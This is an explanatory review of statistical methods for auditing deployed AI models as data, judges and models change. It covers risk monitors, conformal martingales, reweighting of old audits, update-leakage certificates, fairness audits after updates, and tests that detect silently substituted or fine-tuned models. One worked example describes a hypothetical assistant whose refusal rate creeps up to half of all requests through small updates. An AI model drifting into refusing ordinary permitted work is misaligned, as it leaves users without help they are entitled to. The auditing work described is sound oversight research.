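In one test, a small language model answered questions that became harder after step 200, with one labelled and 15 unlabelled answers at each step. The average risk passed the permitted level at step 280. With true labels alone, the monitor raised an alarm at about step 530. Adding machine labels brought the alarm forward to step 509 with the weakest labelling model and step 450 with the strongest, GPT-4.1. These tests permitted a 25% chance of a false alarm, and a stricter limit would delay the alarm further.

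*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) presents a method that needs no labels for data seen during deployment. But *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring* argues that the guarantees of label-free methods depend on assumptions about the deployed model's calibration that are difficult to check. In its experiment on increasingly noisy images, another label-free method raised no alarm during the period tested, although the risk passed the permitted level at step 600.

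All these tests let the system run until there is evidence of harm. Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, instead require evidence that the risk is low. They compute an upper limit on the risk in a recent window, using labels for a random sample of its cases, and let the system answer on its own only while that limit is below a chosen level. Otherwise the system abstains or hands its cases to someone else. With few labels the upper limit is high, so the system also stops answering on its own when there is too little evidence.

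### Weighted conformal martingales

Prinster and colleagues bet on whether new cases still resemble a set of calibration cases. Each case gets a score for how far the model's prediction was from the right answer. The *conformal p-value* of a new case is the share of all the scores, including its own, that are at least as large, with ties broken at random. If nothing has changed, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The bet multiplies the money by

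1 + ε(p − 0.5),

where ε is −1, 0 or 1. With ε = −1, a p-value of 0.1 multiplies the money by 1.4 and a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. The average multiplier is 1 if all p-values are equally likely, and larger if unusually bad predictions have become common.

The standard version tests the null hypothesis that the order of the cases carries no information, so even harmless drift can trigger an alarm. The weighted version in *WATCH* instead tests the null hypothesis that the relation between inputs and right answers has not changed and that the method has correctly estimated how the inputs have shifted.

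Suppose a hospital uses a model to predict sepsis, and its patient population becomes younger. If 25-year-olds are now twice as common, each 25-year-old in the calibration set counts double. As long as the risk at each age has not changed, all weighted p-values are again equally likely and the bet does not make money. If a new microbe makes sepsis more severe in children, some p-values become more likely than others and the money grows.

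The method begins with equal weights and runs a second martingale on the inputs alone. When the second martingale signals a change, a classifier starts learning to tell new inputs from old ones, and its output supplies the weights. If both martingales raise an alarm, Prinster and colleagues conclude that the inputs have moved too far for reweighting to work. If only the main one does, they conclude that the relation between inputs and answers has changed. They would therefore also attribute an alarm to the inputs if the inputs and that relation had changed at once.

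They tested the method on three tabular datasets with shifts that did not push coverage below its 90% target. Averaged over 200 runs, the standard martingale raised an unnecessary alarm on all three datasets, and the weighted one raised none. On mildly corrupted images, the weighted version raised about a third as many unnecessary alarms but missed slightly more real changes.

When the relation between inputs and answers changed, the weighted martingale detected it after 121 to 183 cases on average, while Podkopaev and Ramdas's risk tracking method needed 514 to 985 at the same false-alarm limit of 1%. But this comparison set the tolerance to zero, and the martingale can respond to any change in the scores, including changes too small to matter. An auditor who has specified a tolerable rise in harm still needs risk tracking. The experiments covered only models that predict numbers or image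 classes, and Prinster and colleagues leave generative models and agents to future work.

The monitor in *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) also bets on conformal p-values, but it compares each case with all earlier ones instead of a fixed set, so it needs no baseline period. However, unlike with a fixed reference, cases from after a change gradually join the comparison, so the signal fades, and a change that the monitor does not catch early may come to count as normal.

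### A changed system or a changed judge

Li's method, which has an LLM judge rescore stored items with human labels, uses two betting processes. The main one tests for a fall in the quality of new answers. A cheap judge scores every answer, and a stronger judge scores a random 30%. The other process tests whether the stronger judge has changed. After every five new answers, the stronger judge rescores one of 200 stored items, the *anchor set*, and the process tests whether the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels has changed. The judge scored all 200 items before monitoring began, so the average gap at the start is known exactly.

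If the anchor process raises an alarm before the main one, or within a set number of answers after it (the *guard window*), the verdict is "judge". If the main process raises an alarm and the anchor process raises none by the end of the guard window, the verdict is "system". If only the system has changed, the probability of the verdict "judge" is at most 10%. There is no such limit on the probability of the verdict "system" when only the judge has changed, because a changed judge also distorts the main process, and the verdict depends on which alarm comes first. Li claims a limit for this mistake too in the conclusion, but the proofs do not provide one and the results contradict the claim.

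The table shows the verdicts for streams of 1,200 items in which Li introduced a change after item 300. The last row uses simulated scores from a harsher judge. The two preceding judge changes, a newer model version and a stricter prompt, are real.

| What changed | Verdicts on assistant answers (60 runs) | Verdicts on summaries (60 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| The system only | System 41, judge 2, none 17 | System 56, judge 2, none 2 |
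| The judge: a newer, more lenient version | Judge 60 | Judge 50, none 10 |
| The judge: a stricter prompt, guard window of 300 | Judge 57, system 3 | Judge 60 |
| The system, and the judge by a stricter prompt, guard window of 300 | Judge 53, system 7 | Judge 60 |
| The judge: harsher scores, only 50 anchors, one rescored every 20 items | Judge 12, system 48 | Judge 2, system 58 |

The more lenient version was an easy case for attribution because the main process tests only for falls in quality, so higher scores could not trigger it. Detection was still slow, with a median delay of about 500 answers on the first dataset and 555 on the second. The stricter prompt is a harder test because it lowers the scores and makes a healthy system look worse. The last row shows the result when the main process gathers evidence faster than the anchors do.

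A verdict of "judge" does not rule out that the system has also got worse, as it had in the fourth row. Li counts "judge" as correct there because a changed judge makes the main alarm unreliable. The auditor then has to repair the judge and check the system again. The full set-up costs about 64% as much as having the stronger judge score everything.

### Conformal prediction with an old calibration set

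A conformal predictor with a frozen calibration set is also a fixed-reference audit. The calibration cases set a threshold that about 90% of their scores do not exceed, and each prediction set contains every answer whose score is at or below that threshold. Coverage in service is the probability that the right answer's score is at or below the same threshold. Drift can change this probability by at most its total variation distance, so a drift of 0.05 lowers the guaranteed coverage from 90% to 85%. Drift that doesn't affect the scores has no effect on coverage.

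In 2023, Barber, Candès, Ramdas and Tibshirani proved a more general bound for calibration cases of different ages. The auditor gives each case a weight in advance, usually a smaller one if it is older. For independent cases and a target miss rate α,

coverage ≥ 1 − α − 2 Σ wᵢ · TVᵢ,

where TVᵢ is the total variation between the distribution of case i and that of the new case. The weights are scaled so that they add up to 1 together with the new case's own share. The factor of 2 arises because the proof swaps an old case with the new one, which changes the data in two places.

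Suppose an auditor has collected one labelled case a day for 1,000 days, and the distribution moves by up to 0.0002 a day. With equal weights, the average age of the cases is 500 days and the possible loss is 20 percentage points. If each case's weight shrinks by 1% a day, the weighted average age falls to 99 days and the possible loss to about 4 points, but the threshold becomes about as noisy as one from 200 equally weighted cases. If all the calibration cases date from 1 March, they are equally old, so reweighting them does not help and the auditor needs newer cases.

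Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, use drift detection to decide when to discard old cases. Their method keeps the same threshold throughout a round of predictions, then recomputes it from that round's cases. Each round is three times as long as the last. During a round, the method examines every stretch of cases that ends with the latest case, and divides the difference between observed and expected misses by the square root of the stretch's length. If any result is too large, it starts again with a short round and soon recomputes the threshold from new cases alone. It checks every stretch because an earlier period with too few misses can offset a later one with too many.

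Liang and colleagues measure success by the coverage gap at each moment rather than by average coverage. A method could average 90% coverage by listing every possible answer 90% of the time and none otherwise, which would be useless. For N abrupt changes in T predictions, they prove that their method's average gap is of order √((N + 1)/T) and that no method of this type can do better, apart from constants and logarithmic factors. With three changes in 10,000 predictions, this is 2 percentage points before those factors.

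The alarm level in the proof is too high for most practical uses. With a target of 10% misses, 25 misses in 100 cases give a result of 1.5, about five standard deviations above zero. But for a round that starts at case 10,000, the alarm level is about 78, which would take roughly 7,500 consecutive misses to reach. Detecting drift sooner requires a lower level, which the proof does not cover.

### What each design depends on

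An anytime-valid guarantee limits false alarms, but it does not ensure that the monitor measures the right thing or detects a change in time. Both depend on the data the auditor can get.

| Design | What it needs | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk tracking with true labels | Labels for a representative sample of current traffic | If only complaints get labels, the test tracks the risk among complaints |
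| Risk tracking with added machine labels | Some true labels at every step, from the same traffic as the unlabelled cases | The judge's errors stay in the estimate and can hide a rise in risk or imitate one |
| Upper limit on current risk | Labels for a random sample of the recent window | The limit can be below the true risk, so an unsafe system keeps running |
| Weighted conformal martingale | The right answer for each monitored case; new inputs that overlap with the old ones | There is no score to bet on; without overlap, harmless drift can raise an alarm |
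| Anchor set | Human labels that still express the right standard; items similar to current traffic | A new standard looks like a changed judge; a judge that changed only on new topics looks unchanged |
| Renewed conformal calibration | The right answer soon after each prediction | The old threshold stays in use and nobody sees coverage fall |

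## How a dated result can be corrected, renewed or limited to what changed

When monitoring shows that something has changed, the auditor has to decide how much of the March result still holds. A complete new audit may be too slow or too expensive. If only the mix of users has changed, the auditor can sometimes calculate the new harmful-answer rate from the old answers.

### Reweighting old answers

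Suppose that 8,000 of the 10,000 test prompts in March came from ordinary users and 2,000 from software developers, in proportion to the traffic at the time. Four answers to ordinary users and six answers to developers were harmful, which gives rates of 0.05% and 0.3%. By September, developers send half of all prompts. The *density ratio* of a prompt is its probability in September divided by its probability in March. It is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for ordinary users and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for developers. Counting each old answer that many times gives a corrected rate of

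(4 × 0.625 + 6 × 2.5) / 10,000 = 0.175%.

This calculation updates the prompts but keeps the March model and judge, so it is correct only if neither has changed. Each group must also still ask the same kinds of questions. If a fresh count in September finds a rate of 0.3%, the new mix of users accounts for 0.075 percentage points of the 0.2-point increase. The rest must have another cause, such as an update to the model or sampling error.

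The corrected rate is also less precise. Its standard error is about 0.06 percentage points, twice that of the original rate, because the six harmful answers to developers now make up 86% of the estimate.

Reweighting fails for users who were absent in March. Suppose the provider has since started admitting children, and a tenth of September's prompts come from them. The March audit has no answers to children that could be given more weight, and calculating the density ratio would require dividing by zero. Without other information, harmful answers to children could add anything from 0 to 10 percentage points to the overall rate. The average weight of the old answers can warn of this problem, because it should be close to 1 and would here be 0.9. Many analysts rescale the weights to average exactly 1, which hides the warning sign.

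Stored answers cannot reliably show how often an updated model produces a harmful behaviour that the old model almost never produced. An auditor who can compute both models' probabilities for the old model's stored answers can weight each one by its new probability divided by its old one. In principle, this estimates the new model's harmful-answer rate without generating new answers. But suppose an update raises the probability of a harmful behaviour from one in a billion to 1%. The chance that 10,000 stored answers contain even one example is about 1 in 100,000, so the estimate for this behaviour is almost always zero. If the sample does contain one, that answer gets a weight of ten million, and the estimated rate is 100,000%. The estimate is correct on average over all possible samples, but no single sample can give the true rate of 1%.

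### Predicting scores that the auditor cannot collect

Privacy audits often lack suitable comparison data. To find out whether a model reveals what it was trained on, an auditor compares its outputs on examples from the training set (members) with its outputs on examples it has never seen (non-members). This comparison is fair only if both groups come from the same population. If the only available non-members are newer than the training data, the auditor may mistake the difference in age for a privacy leak.

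Yang, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *Shift-Aware Score Transport for Privacy Auditing Without Retraining*, propose a correction for cases where the auditor cannot retrain the model. From the available non-members, the method learns how an example's score depends on its embedding z. It then predicts the scores that non-members would get if they resembled the training data. For every score s,

predicted share of scores up to s = average of F(s | z) over the embeddings z of members,

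where F(s | z) is the share of scores up to s among available non-members with embedding z. One version of the method predicts only the average score for each embedding and carries over the individual deviations from it. The other predicts the whole distribution.

The method assumes that non-members with the same embedding have the same distribution of scores in both populations. It also needs available non-members that cover the range of the training data, and has to extrapolate where they don't. When Yang and colleagues compared the predictions with the scores of suitable non-members, which a real auditor would not have, the true scores were either about as predicted or higher. Predictions that are too low make the privacy leak look larger than it is.

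The method tests its extrapolation on data with known scores. It sorts non-members (examples the model was not trained on) by how closely they resemble the training data, learns from the least similar ones and predicts the scores of the most similar ones. The error shows how much the prediction inflates the audit result across that difference in similarity. Repeating the test with groups that are closer together or further apart gives an estimate of how the error grows with the difference. The method then subtracts a high estimate of the error (the 95th percentile) for the difference that the real prediction has to cover.

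The method guarantees that the corrected result will probably not exceed the one the auditor would have obtained with suitable non-members. This guarantee holds only if the real prediction errors are no worse than those in the rehearsals at the same distance, the errors grow with distance, and the rehearsals cover the real distance. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the method has no formal validity guarantee under assumptions an auditor could realistically verify.

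The experiments give a lower limit on μ, a measure of privacy loss. μ is 0 when members and non-members are indistinguishable, and 1 when telling them apart is as hard as telling apart two normal distributions whose means differ by one standard deviation. In one experiment, a language model was trained on scientific papers posted in February 2023, and the available non-members were papers from February 2026. The limit was 1.49 with suitable non-members, and the two versions of the correction gave 1.37 and 1.39. In another experiment, the available non-members were strongly brightened photographs. The limit was 0.76 with suitable non-members, 1.51 when the difference in brightness was ignored, and 0.42 after the correction. The corrected figure is safe as a lower limit, but it is little more than half of the figure from suitable data.

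Neither version worked well everywhere, so Yang and colleagues recommend reporting the larger of the two limits. But the guarantee applies to each version separately, so if each limit has a 5% chance of being too high, the chance for the larger one can be as high as 10%.

### Declaring where an update may change behaviour

When the model itself has changed, an auditor may still be able to rely on the old result for inputs that the update did not affect. Some rules already allow for planned changes. The EU AI Act requires no new assessment for changes that the initial assessment covered, and the US Food and Drug Administration lets makers of medical devices specify modifications in advance. These rules depend on evidence that an update changed only what the plan allowed.

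*Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026) presents a method for producing this evidence. Before training, the developer specifies a *declared change envelope*, the set of inputs on which the update may change the model's decisions, such as medical questions. The developer also publishes a cryptographic hash of the rule that defines this set, so that anyone can later check that the rule has not changed. After training, the auditor gives the same inputs to the old and new models and measures *leakage*, the share of inputs outside the envelope on which their decisions differ. Measuring leakage does not require knowing the right answers.

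The auditor bets against the hypothesis that leakage is at least a tolerance ε, and issues a certificate once the bet has won enough. The bet is anytime-valid, so an update that leaks more than ε has at most a probability α of ever getting a certificate. With ε = 2% and α = 5%, any valid test needs at least 149 inputs without a changed decision, because 0.98¹⁴⁹ is just under 5%. Usama and Qadir's test needs 172 because it spreads part of its stake over leakage rates between 0 and 2%. If the true leakage is 1%, their test needs about 1,070 inputs.

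A limit on change across all inputs would work less well, because a useful update should change some decisions. One update in the study taught a model to file science and technology news under "Business". News classification made up 8.9% of the inputs, and the update changed 23.7% of those decisions. These changes alone affected 2.1% of all inputs, so the update would fail a 2% limit on overall change even with no leakage.

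Usama and Qadir tested updates on up to 34,136 multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven areas and found large leakage, meaning changes to decisions outside the area being updated. A medical update to the language model Qwen2.5-7B changed 22.1% of decisions on medical questions and 9.9% of decisions on everything else. An ordinary accuracy test would have missed the changes outside medicine, because accuracy there rose by 1.1 points even though 7.7% of answers switched between right and wrong. A news update changed 21.8% of decisions on unrelated questions. In that update's training data, "Business" was always option C, and most of the changed answers to unrelated questions had switched to C. Shuffling the options during training reduced the leakage to 7.9%.

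Leakage fell much further when training also penalised KL divergence from the old model on unlabelled prompts in the same question format. With a strong penalty, leakage was 1.4% for the medical update and 1.1% for the news update. Updates with this penalty could usually get a certificate for ε = 5% after a few hundred to a few thousand inputs, but the small gain in medical accuracy shrank on one of the two main models. Across 256 trained variants, leakage closely tracked the average KL divergence outside the envelope. However, leakage ranged from 1.4% to 5.2% among variants with an average between 0.01 and 0.03 nats, so the divergence cannot replace the direct count.

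Suppose the assistant's developer declares that only answers to questions about medicines, which make up 8% of traffic, have changed, and the auditor certifies that the judge's label has changed on at most 2% of all other prompts. If the harmful-answer rate on those other prompts was 0.1%, it is now at most 2.1%. For medicines, the auditor has to collect and label new answers. The certificate greatly reduces the work if an uncertainty of 2 percentage points is acceptable, but it does little to rule out a tripling of the harmful-answer rate from 0.1% to 0.3%.

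The average can also hide a small area in which nearly everything has changed, so areas that matter need their own certificates. In one experiment, an update meant to alter 400 facts had an overall leakage of 5.3% but changed about 90% of the answers to related questions about other subjects. The leaked share of all traffic can also grow if traffic later shifts. If no kind of prompt outside the envelope becomes more than 2.5 times as common, that share can grow by a factor of at most 2.5.

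The method does not yet work for open-ended conversation. Processing prompts in batches of a different size changes tiny rounding errors in the model's calculations. In the multiple-choice tests, this altered less than 1% of the decisions of the two main models. In conversations, it altered the substance of 11% to 21% of their responses, so even an unchanged model could not get a certificate that at most 5% of its responses had changed.

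### Several updates and reused audit data

If the first and last models in a series of updates decide differently on an input outside every envelope, at least one update must have changed the decision on that input, and that change counted as leakage for that update. The share of such inputs is therefore at most the sum of the leaked shares of the individual updates, just as for total variation. If each update leaks 5%, the limit reaches 100% after 20 updates and no longer excludes anything.

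Usama and Qadir applied four updates in sequence, using the penalty on KL divergence each time.

| Change outside all four envelopes | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Measured, without the penalty | 19.0% | 41.1% |
| Measured, with the penalty | 4.3% | 5.8% |
| Limit from adding four certificates | 12.0% | 17.6% |
| Limit from comparing the first and last models directly | 5.2% | 6.8% |

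An auditor who can still run the original model should therefore compare that model directly with the latest one. Even then, each update adds an envelope, so the result covers less and less of the traffic. The four envelopes here add up to about 41% of the test inputs.

The certificate also requires audit inputs that nobody has used to train or choose the model. Suppose a developer tests four candidate updates on the same inputs and releases whichever one passes. If all four leak slightly more than the tolerance and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 20%. The developer then builds the next update on the one that passed, so the next model also depends on which inputs happened to be in the audit set. Repeated rounds can produce a series of models whose outputs stay the same on the audit inputs but change freely on other inputs.

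The simplest remedy is to use fresh inputs for every update. The auditor can reuse old inputs by accounting for every series of choices the developer might have made, but the test must then be much stricter. With four candidates per round, there are 4⁴ = 256 possible series by the fourth round, and the permitted error for each certificate falls to about 0.0007%. Reusing the inputs is harmless if the developer never sees the results and chooses every update for other reasons.

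### Updates that keep the audited value

If a provider replaces the entire model, too many decisions may change for a leakage certificate to work, but the auditor may still be able to show that the audited property has kept its value. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, study this for *statistical parity*, the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. The provider tells the auditor which class of models it might switch to. The auditor estimates the gap from a sample of the old model's decisions, then searches the new class for models whose gap is within ε of the old model's, which Ajarra and Basu call the *prospect class*.

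For a class of N models, the sample size needed to find one suitable model with probability 1 − δ is of the order of

(18/ε²) · ln(8N/δ).

Halving ε quadruples the required sample. Increasing N from a thousand to a million enlarges it by only 58% when δ is 5%. For infinite classes, Ajarra and Basu replace ln N with a measure called the *SP dimension*. It counts the ways models in the class can sort a set of cases, but counts two ways as one if they treat the groups alike. For example, straight lines can sort three points in a plane in eight ways, but only five of these differ in how they treat the two groups. If the SP dimension is infinite, no sample is large enough.

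The experiments replaced a simple statistical model with a neural network or a random forest, on data about criminal defendants and school students. With 1,000 labelled cases, the error in the estimated gap was 2.3 percentage points for the defendants and 0.8 for the students. Both errors exceed the study's tolerance of 0.5 points, so an auditor would need more cases to enforce that tolerance.

A model's decisions can change even when the gap between groups stays the same. A hiring tool that accepts 50% of men and 40% of women has a gap of 10 points, as does one that accepts 15% of men and 5% of women. A tool that accepts 40% of men and 50% of women also has a 10-point gap, because statistical parity ignores which group does better. Approving a whole class of models is mainly useful when a provider needs permission before the new model exists, since the auditor can measure the model's gap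 directly once it does.

### Comparing group gaps after an update

To check whether an update narrowed the gap between two groups, an auditor can run the updated model and the frozen original on the same new cases. This removes differences between the two samples, but the comparison can still be biased because an audit usually reports the size of a gap without its sign (Ceross and Zhu, 2026, *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*). Like an estimated divergence, the measured gap is then above zero on average even if the true gap is zero.

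In one example, the original model has no gap and the update creates one of 5 percentage points. Each audit has 500 cases from one group and 2,000 from the other. The measured gap averages 1.99 points for the original model and 5.04 for the updated one, so the estimated increase is about 3.05 points instead of 5. Averaging over ten periods reduces the random variation by about two thirds but leaves the bias unchanged. A standard 95% interval then contains the true increase in only 12% of simulated audits. In 58% of them, it still leads to the correct conclusion that the gap has grown, and it never leads to a wrong one.

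Wrong conclusions occurred in other simulations. Ceross and Zhu simulated 20 histories of regular updates and audited each one 100 times, with 1,250 cases in each of ten periods. An audit was conclusive only if its interval lay entirely above, entirely below or entirely within the range from −0.5 to 0.5 points. All the intervals come from the *bootstrap*, which repeatedly draws samples from the observed cases and recalculates the result. The percentile method takes the middle 95% of these results, and the basic method mirrors that interval around the original estimate.

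| Method | Intervals containing the true change | Correct conclusions | Wrong conclusions | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 92.20% | 78 | 3 | 1,919 |
| Basic | 84.55% | 376 | 43 | 1,581 |
| Basic, with smaller resamples | 78.55% | 508 | 64 | 1,428 |

The percentile and basic intervals have the same width and use the same data, but the basic method led to a conclusion five times as often. About 10% of those conclusions were wrong, compared with 4% for the percentile method. Thirteen of the 43 errors were claims that the gap had narrowed when it had not. These figures cover only one measure, the share of true positives that each model finds. The better method varied across the study's other settings, so the auditor needs to check the chosen method on simulated data that resemble the real audit.

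An audit's conclusion can depend on how the auditor weights the cases, even when the predictions are the same. Ceross and Zhu compared false positive rates for white and Black people in US census data on employment. Updating the model narrowed the gap by 0.69 points when every record counted equally, but widened it by 0.53 points when each record counted for the number of people it represented. In both calculations, updating raised the rate for Black people.

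### Replacing the reference

After approving an update, an auditor could store the new version's outputs as the next reference. Later comparisons would then stop flagging changes the auditor has already accepted. But the auditor would compare each version only with the one before.

Suppose each of ten updates raises the assistant's refusal rate by 4 percentage points, and the auditor approves any update with a PSI below the customary 0.10. The table compares refusals with all other answers and leaves out sampling error.

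| Version | Refusal rate | PSI against the previous version | PSI against March |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 9.9% | – | – |
| 1 | 13.9% | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| 2 | 17.9% | 0.012 | 0.055 |
| 3 | 21.9% | 0.010 | 0.112 |
| 5 | 29.9% | 0.008 | 0.271 |
| 10 | 49.9% | 0.006 | 0.882 |

All ten updates pass easily, yet the assistant ends up refusing half of all requests. Compared with the March reference, the third version would have failed, and the fifth would have exceeded the usual threshold for action, 0.25. Adding up the ten scores would not reveal the problem, because they total only 0.088. With two categories, PSI is the change in a share multiplied by the change in its log-odds. Each update makes a tenth of the total change in the share, so the ten scores add up to a tenth of the PSI for the whole change. The total variation distances for the ten updates do add up to the distance for the whole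 change, 0.40.

If only the first version is checked for harmful answers, and each later version is approved because it is similar to the previous one, nobody has examined the tenth version for harm. It is safer to compare each version with both the previous version and the last one to receive a full audit. The first comparison shows which update caused a change, and the second shows how much has changed in total since the audit.

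Sometimes the old reference is out of date and a new one is appropriate. In *Anytime Solver Evaluation with a Normalized Signed Primal Integral*, Rascoussier, Billot and colleagues (2026) show how a new reference affects scores when the systems stay the same. They study programs that plan delivery routes, and score each program on how far its solutions are from the best one known and how quickly it improves them. In 8,800 one-hour runs on 212 problems, the programs found better solutions than the best previously known for 54 problems. The researchers then scored the same runs against both the old and the new best solutions.

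Every program's average score got worse under the new reference, although the runs were identical. Under the old reference, 148 runs had negative scores, meaning they had on balance beaten the best known solutions. Under the new one, no run had a negative score. The order of the programs stayed the same in every group of problems, so a claim that one program was better than another still held, but a claim that a program had reached a certain score might not. Scores against the old reference measure how much progress a program made on earlier knowledge, while scores against the new one measure how close it came to the best solution known today. Rascoussier and colleagues advise giving each reference a fixed version number and never mixing scores from different versions.

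The choice of reference can also decide whether a system passes. *Information and reference requirements for auditing collider classifiers* (Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues, 2026) examines programs that pick out interesting particle collisions. A program passes an audit if its accuracy under new conditions is no more than a set amount below a reference. Suppose an ideal version reaches 90% under the original conditions, while the version in use reaches 86% under those conditions and 84% under the new ones. If the permitted drop is 3 points, the program passes against its own earlier accuracy, which is 2 points higher, but fails against the ideal, which is 6 points higher. Both results are correct, because the program has not deteriorated much but is still too far below the ideal.

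In 19,680 pairs of simulated audits, Fernández-Barrios and colleagues changed how they measured accuracy, which also changed the reference. This turned 536 passes into undecided results and 226 undecided results into passes. Because both changed at once, the figures do not show how much the reference alone contributed. The changed results also cannot be counted as errors, because the two audits in each pair tested different claims.

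An auditor who changes the reference after seeing the labels can pick one that lets the system pass, and the stated error rate then no longer applies. The new reference and the reasons for the change should therefore be recorded before the next audit begins. Scoring the same system against both references on the day of the change shows how much of any jump in the published figures comes from the change of reference.

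## Experiments that test whether a changed model is noticed

An auditor needs to know which changes a comparison with the reference would reveal. Auditors can rarely learn this from deployed services, because outsiders seldom find out what the provider changed. Researchers therefore change a language model on purpose, or replace it with another, and count how often a test detects the change. They also compare two sets of answers from the same model to count false alarms.

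The experiments test changes a provider might make without telling anyone. *Quantization* stores a model's weights with fewer digits, which makes the model cheaper to run. *Fine-tuning* trains it further on new examples. A *system prompt* adds standing instructions that users may not see. A dishonest provider can also serve a cheap model under the name of an expensive one.

### Scores for one behaviour

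The behaviour-shift test by Richter and colleagues compares behaviour scores, such as toxicity ratings, between the approved model's answers and the current model's. In one use they describe, a regulator keeps the approved model's answers and collects the current model's by posing as an ordinary customer.

A small neural network φ makes the comparison. It learns from earlier prompts which scores are typical of the old model, and gives those scores higher values, always between −½ and ½. If the old model's answer to the next prompt scores b and the current model's answer scores b′, the auditor's imaginary money grows or shrinks by the factor

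(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε,

where ε is the tolerance. The auditor raises an alarm at 20 times the starting amount, as in other betting tests with a 5% limit on false alarms. The tolerance refers to a distance of its own: the largest difference between the two models' average values of φ that any permitted network can produce.

To try the test without a tolerance, Richter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral models of seven or eight billion parameters on 50,000 unsafe answers. They saved ten copies of each model as the fine-tuning gradually removed its safety training. The behaviour score was a commercial classifier's toxicity rating. The test raised an alarm within 2,000 prompts in almost 80% of runs even for the Llama copies closest to the original, and it needed fewer prompts for more distant copies.

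With unchanged models, the test raised one false alarm in 24 runs for Llama and none for Mistral or Gemma. A standard test, repeated after every batch of answers, raised two for Llama, none for Mistral and two for Gemma. These counts are too small to rank the tests, since one alarm in 24 runs is compatible with a true rate as high as 21%. The proof supports the 5% limit on false alarms better than these counts do.

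In other experiments, Richter and colleagues fine-tuned five copies of Llama 3 on tasks unrelated to toxicity, such as mathematics and translation. Average toxicity rose, and one of the five became more toxic than a copy trained specifically to refuse less. With the tolerance set to the distance that changing the sampling settings produces, the test detected all five copies in every run.

A test with a wide tolerance can miss the complete replacement of a model. For translation, Richter and colleagues set the tolerance to the distance between Llama 3's translations with and without worked examples in the prompt. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the examples made little difference, and the test almost always detected within 100 prompts that Aya, a specialised multilingual model, had replaced Llama. With the 70-billion-parameter model, the examples helped a lot, so the tolerance was about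 eight times as wide. Replacing that model with a larger Aya raised the average translation score from 0.079 to 0.123, but none of the ten runs detected the change within 600 prompts.

More prompts do not always solve this problem. Richter and colleagues argue that the test eventually detects any change larger than the tolerance ε, but their argument fails when ε is above zero. Suppose a judge gives only the scores 0 and 1, and an update raises the share of 1s from 45% to 55%. If φ can range from −0.45 to 0.45, the distance is 0.09, well above a tolerance of 0.05. The best bet makes the money grow by only about 1% per prompt, and dividing by e^0.05 then removes about 5%. The money therefore shrinks, and an alarm is very unlikely however long the test runs, though the 5% limit on false alarms still holds.

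### The wording of answers

An auditor who does not know which behaviour might change can compare the text itself. *Model Equality Testing*, by Gao, Liang and Guestrin, uses maximum mean discrepancy with a kernel that counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. The squared distance is

average match within the reference answers + average match within the service's answers − 2 × average match between the two sets.

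A kernel that counted only identical answers would in theory detect any difference, but a small sample may contain no two identical answers to count. Comparing answers position by position finds partial agreement even in small samples.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin asked five models to continue 25 short passages from Wikipedia. With an average of ten continuations per passage (250 in total), their test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked versions. A watermark is a statistical pattern that lets a provider recognise its own output. Power was much lower when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. The test could also detect fine-tuning on computer code from continuations of Wikipedia passages, with a power above 50% after 42 training steps. It told almost all pairs of different models apart every time. The exceptions were pairs within the Llama family, such as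 Llama 3.1 with 8 and with 70 billion parameters, which it distinguished about 75% of the time.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses the reference model's probabilities. The auditor sends each of 100 ordinary user prompts to the service once and generates 100 answers to each prompt with a local copy of the reference model. To score an answer, the auditor finds each token's rank in the reference model's list of likely next tokens and averages the logarithms of these ranks, so an answer containing only top-ranked tokens scores zero.

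For each prompt, the auditor then calculates what share of the local answers score lower than the service's answer. If the service runs the reference model, this share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so about ten of the 100 shares should be below 0.1. A standard test of uniformity measures how far the shares depart from this pattern. The method requires a reference model that the auditor can download and run.

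*DiFR* (2025) points out that both tests check whether a service's answers are consistent with the reference model's distribution, and that neither reproduces an answer from the same random seed. Passing either test therefore cannot confirm which model produced any particular answer.

*Model Equality Testing* also reports an audit of 31 commercial endpoints (an endpoint is one model offered by one provider) for four Llama models in summer 2024. An endpoint failed only if its answers differed from those of both the 32-bit and 16-bit versions of Meta's published weights. Eleven failed, compared with fewer than one expected from a 1% false-alarm rate. The answers from Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from the published model's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. Testing each endpoint cost less than a dollar.

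An endpoint that fails a test may still be running the right model. The text-matching test raised an alarm in every run when Zhu and colleagues applied it to Mistral 7B on a Hugging Face service. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. After they restored the space, the alarm rate fell to 21%, close to the rank test's 19%. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) also reports large distances between copies of the same model, even at a reputable provider, and warns that differences in serving software can lead to false results.

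### Choices from a short list

Two newer tests record only which option a model picks. In one, AgentProv, Wang and colleagues give the model a task, such as scheduling a meeting, and several tools that could all do it. The tools have closely matched descriptions and appear in random order, but models still have stable preferences for some tool names. The auditor repeats each of 20 tasks 50 times and compares how often the model picks each tool with how often the reference model does. The auditor then shuffles the labels "reference" and "service" 1,000 times to find out how large a difference chance can produce.

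With 50 repetitions per task, this test distinguished the two models in all 630 pairs formed from 36 downloadable models, and it raised no false alarms when comparing each model with itself. Some pairs consisted of a fine-tuned model and the model it was built from. With five repetitions per task, the test distinguished the models in only 66% of the pairs.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies relays, which are companies that pass users' requests on to other firms' models. The test asks a model to choose from a small set of letters, numbers or colours. For example, models pick some numbers more often than others when asked for a random one, and these numbers differ between models. The auditor sends 250 requests spread over five such questions and compares the answers with those from the official service.

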